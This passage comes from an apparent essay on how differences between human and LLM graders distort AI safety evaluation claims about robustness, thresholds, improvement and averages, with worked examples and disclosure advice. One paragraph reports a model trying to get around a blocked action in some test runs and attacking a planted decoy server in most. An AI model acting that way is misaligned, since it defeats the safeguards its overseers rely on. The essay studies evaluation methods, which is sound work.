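The choice of measure probably made the problem worse. OpenAI reported how well each model resisted the most harmful 10 percent of attempts, and false alarms tend to fall in that group. Suppose a model gives only safe responses, but the autograder scores 5 percent of them as completely harmful. The model's average score over all attempts falls from 1 to 0.95, while its average over the worst 10 percent falls to 0.5.

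OpenAI gives no corrected scores for this test and does not say how many responses from each model the reviewers read. If they read only responses marked as failures, they could find false alarms but not harmful responses that the autograder had missed. Their review is reason to withdraw the claim that o3 was clearly more robust than the Claude models, but it does not show that the models were equally robust. Even allowing for the grading errors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly less robust than the other four models.

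A shared grader doesn't make the tasks fair either. Another of OpenAI's tests used conversations in which red-teamers, people who deliberately look for failures, had targeted particular OpenAI models. OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. It warns that the comparison isn't strict, since other models may have weaknesses that the conversations don't test.

Anthropic checked its test of political bias by having a second grader, GPT-5, rescore a sample of 250 prompts that the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4, one of the tested models. Staff traced this gap to a difference in standards. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them hadn't engaged with the request, while Claude did not. Anthropic could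 identify the cause because both graders had scored the same material.

### Claims about a threshold

To compare a model's score with a threshold, the graders who scored the model have to be linked to the standard used to set the threshold. Suppose experts define a dangerous level of capability as a score of 50. If an LLM judge gives a model 46 and its scores run 5 points below the experts', the model scores 51 on the experts' scale, which is over the threshold. Linking this judge to ten others would not help if none of these judges has graded a response that the experts also graded.

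An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with thresholds for "High" biological and chemical capability.

| Test | Type of answer | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | Multiple choice | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
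| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Open-ended | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Open-ended | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Scores on the multiple-choice tests can be compared without a link between graders. GPT-6 Sol's shortfall of 0.8 points on tacit knowledge may therefore be due to chance, but it can't be due to a strict judge.

The open-ended tests do need a link. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says that the 54 percent for ProtocolQA is the consensus score of nineteen scientists with PhDs, who answered questions about how to fix a faulty laboratory protocol. If one grader scored both the scientists and the models, its offset cancels out of the comparison, provided that it treats human and AI answers alike. If different graders scored them, the comparison also includes the difference between those graders. The account of the test doesn't identify who or what graded either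 group.

An unknown difference between graders matters more when a score is close to its threshold. GPT-6 Sol would reach the ProtocolQA threshold only if its grader were at least 9.6 points stricter than the scientists' grader. That is a large difference, although sampling error alone gives Sol's score a margin of about 9 points on a 108-question test. On TroubleshootingBench, Luna is only 2.2 points over the threshold, so a slightly lenient grader could account for the result. OpenAI treated both models as having High capability anyway, so a grading error on these tests would not have removed the safeguards.

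If a threshold concerns attack success, the number of attempts matters too. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of $N$ responses. If the judge wrongly flags a safe response with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful response still fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

With $f$ at 1 percent, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 10 percent over 10 attempts and 63 percent over 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for wrong flags substantially lowered the reported success rates of several attacks. It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, where its multi-turn jailbreak test requires both the model and the grader to withstand every attempt.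 Two labs with the same judge and threshold could therefore reach different conclusions because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

### Claims that a model has improved

Comparing a new model's score with the figure in its predecessor's system card assumes that the grader hasn't changed. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns against such comparisons because its policies, graders and datasets "evolve over time", and instead includes older models in the same tables. Google gives a similar warning in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, citing improved automated evaluations and updated sets of queries.

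OpenAI has rescored older models in several recent cards:

| Card | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) | Ran two new tests on the August version of GPT-5 as well as the October one |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Recomputed older models' scores on HealthBench after changing its implementation |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Updated five alignment tests, then ran both GPT-6 Astra and older models on the new versions |

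The last case shows why rescoring is necessary. The main text reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5 percent of runs. On the updated test, it did so in 7.3 percent. Its rate of attacking a planted decoy server also rose, from 55.4 to 59.6 percent. The changes could come from the tasks, the grading or chance. On the updated blocked-action test, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was 4.3 percent, 3 points below Sol's. Comparing Luna's rate with Sol's old 5 percent would make the two models look nearly equal.

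It is usually less clear whether a single grader version scored every column of a table. In the GPT-5 addendum, OpenAI mentions "LLM-based grading models" without naming them. The 2026 cards name a few graders, such as GPT-4o for a test of gender stereotypes, but not those for the main safety categories. Rerunning the older models makes it likely that one version scored them all, but a reader can't confirm it.

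A significance test cannot separate a change in the model from a change in the grader. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI uses McNemar's test, which depends on the prompts where one model passes and the other fails. The drop on gory content, from 0.867 to 0.703, was significant. If different versions of the grader had scored the two models, a difference between the versions could have produced a significant result even for identical responses.

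When the improvement is large, the grader's version matters less. In the GPT-5 addendum, the share of acceptable responses in mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926. A more lenient grader could account for that rise only if it increased the share by about 0.65 on the same responses, which is hard to believe. The rise from 0.780 to 0.791 on threatening hate speech in the same table could easily come from a small change in grading.

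Even large gains can overstate the improvement if the test favours the new model. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was just as unsafe overall, but failed on different prompts, would score better on these tests. Rescoring both models with the same grader doesn't remove this advantage.

Two tests also don't provide independent confirmation if they rely on the same grader. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the jailbreak test uses the same policy graders as the tests of disallowed content. If those graders are too lenient with a new model's style of answer, the model will appear to improve on both.

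Readers can still compare models across a series of cards if each card includes the previous model. Suppose one card scores models 1 and 2 at 80 and 85, and the next, with a stricter grader, scores models 2 and 3 at 78 and 81. Comparing model 3's score directly with model 1's suggests a gain of 1 point. Adding the gains within each card cancels out each grader's offset and gives $5 + 3 = 8$. For this to work, the graders' offsets must be constant and the tasks must stay comparable. Model 2 must also be the same version in both cards, and OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models come from their latest versions.

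### Claims about an average

When several graders contribute to an average, the mix of graders affects the result. Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and both would score 70 out of 100 if human graders, all applying the same standard, scored every response. An LLM judge gives scores 10 points higher than the humans do. The humans grade 60 percent of model A's responses and 30 percent of model B's, and the judge grades the rest.

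| Model | Humans' average | Judge's average | Graded by humans | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 60% | 74 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 30% | 77 |

Model B appears 3 points safer than model A because the judge scored 70 percent of model B's responses and 40 percent of model A's. Multiplying that difference of 30 percentage points by the 10-point offset gives the false 3-point gap. A change of reviewers distorts a trend in the same way.

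Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this error, because they measure how much the gap would vary if the team drew new responses and divided the grading in the same way, and the judge would be 10 points more lenient each time. With 1,000 responses per model and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 1.7 to 4.3 points, although the true gap is zero. With 10,000 responses per model, it narrows to between 2.6 and 3.4 points.

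In Zhang's data, for example, the usual 95 percent interval for DeepSeek's harmful rate runs from about 10 to 17 percent with one judge prompt and from about 33 to 42 percent with another. The judge graded the same responses both times.

Responses scored by both the humans and the judge would let the team correct for the 10 points. If there are none, but the team assigned responses to graders at random, it can compare the models separately under each grader. Both comparisons in the table give a gap of zero.

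Averaging over categories can also mislead, because different graders often score different categories. If experts score chemistry and a judge that scores 10 points higher than they do scores cybersecurity, a model that the experts would give 70 in both will get 70 in chemistry and 80 in cybersecurity. The reported average of 75 matches neither grader's standard, and the model wrongly appears weaker in chemistry. Comparing it with another model is still sound if the same graders scored the same categories for both, because the offsets cancel within each category.

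Reporting the categories separately also limits the effect of one disputed category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench. Across Zhang's twelve prompts, the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Copyright alone can therefore move the overall rate by up to 9.9 points.

An average safety score may be hard to interpret even when all the graders are on a common scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found three broad dimensions, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests. Averaging such benchmarks can cancel out real differences between models,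 and correcting the graders' offsets won't recover them.

### When the choice of grader matters less

If a task has one correct answer, the same program can check every model's responses, so there are no graders to link, though the program still has to recognise the answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade nine models' answers to 22 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already graded. The two judges agreed on 99.6 percent of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 percentage points. One of the few tasks with weaker agreement had a mismatch between true-or-false answers and letters, which the team corrected before computing the scores.

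A simple automatic check is not enough to grade open-ended responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a jailbreak that had a success rate of zero against every model when a program graded responses by searching for set phrases. With another judge, the success rate was as high as 43 percent, even against GPT models.

Judges often agree less on whether a jailbreak succeeded. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences against multi-turn attacks, found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on the same samples, so it reports its results under several judges.

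Some open-ended safety scores do hold up when the judge changes. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models recognise and respond to physical risks, two other judges rescored five models' responses after GPT-5. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points. The results for one of the benchmark's two tracks also show why the average size of the change is a poor guide:

| Tested model | GPT-5's score | Change with Claude Sonnet 5 | Change with Gemini 3.7 Flash |
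|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3 | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The two judges changed the scores by similar amounts, 1.1 and 1.0 points on average. But Claude lowered all five scores almost equally, so the ranking stayed the same. Gemini raised some and lowered others, which moved EmbodiSafety-4B from second place to fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first and Qwen3.5-4B last under all three judges.

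### What a report should disclose

A reader can check most of these claims if the developer publishes a few facts about the grading. Suppose that, in the example with models A and B, each model has 1,000 responses and the humans also score 100 of the judge's responses from each model. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Example |
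|---|---|
| Who graded what | Model A: humans 600, judge 400. Model B: humans 300, judge 700 |
| Number of components | 1 |
| Responses scored by both humans and judge | 100 from model A, 100 from model B |
| Weakest link | Humans to judge: 10 points, with a 95 percent margin of 2 points |
| Judge version | Exact model version, full prompt, rubric, sampling settings and dates of use |

If several people did the grading, each needs a separate entry, because one may be connected to the judge and another may not. A report with more than one component should also list the models and categories in each, and should not rank models across components without stating the assumption that connects them, such as a limit on the difference between the graders.

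The uncertainty stated for a claim should include the error of the weakest link. Here, the judge's share of the grading differs by 30 percentage points between the models, so a 2-point error in the offset changes the gap between them by 0.6 points. Combined with the sampling error, this gives the corrected gap a margin of about 1.4 points. When model B is compared with a threshold on the human scale, the 2-point error is multiplied by the judge's full share of model B's grading, which adds 1.4 points of uncertainty.

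The shared responses need a separate count for each model because the total doesn't show whether anyone could have detected the judge favouring one of them. With 100 shared responses from each of two models, the estimated difference in the judge's leniency towards them has a margin of error of about 4 points.

A developer making a claim about a threshold should also state who graded the responses or expert answers that set it. If the developer claims improvement, it should state whether the same judge version scored both models. The full prompt matters as much as the judge's name, since rewording the prompt alone changed DeepSeek's harmful rate by up to 20 percentage points in Zhang's study.

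Evaluators can safely publish the grading graph of a safety evaluation, even though much of the other material is too dangerous to release. An outsider can count the graph's components and shared responses from a list of anonymous response numbers, each with its model, task category and graders. An auditor with access to the transcripts would still have to confirm that two graders listed under one number had read the same text.
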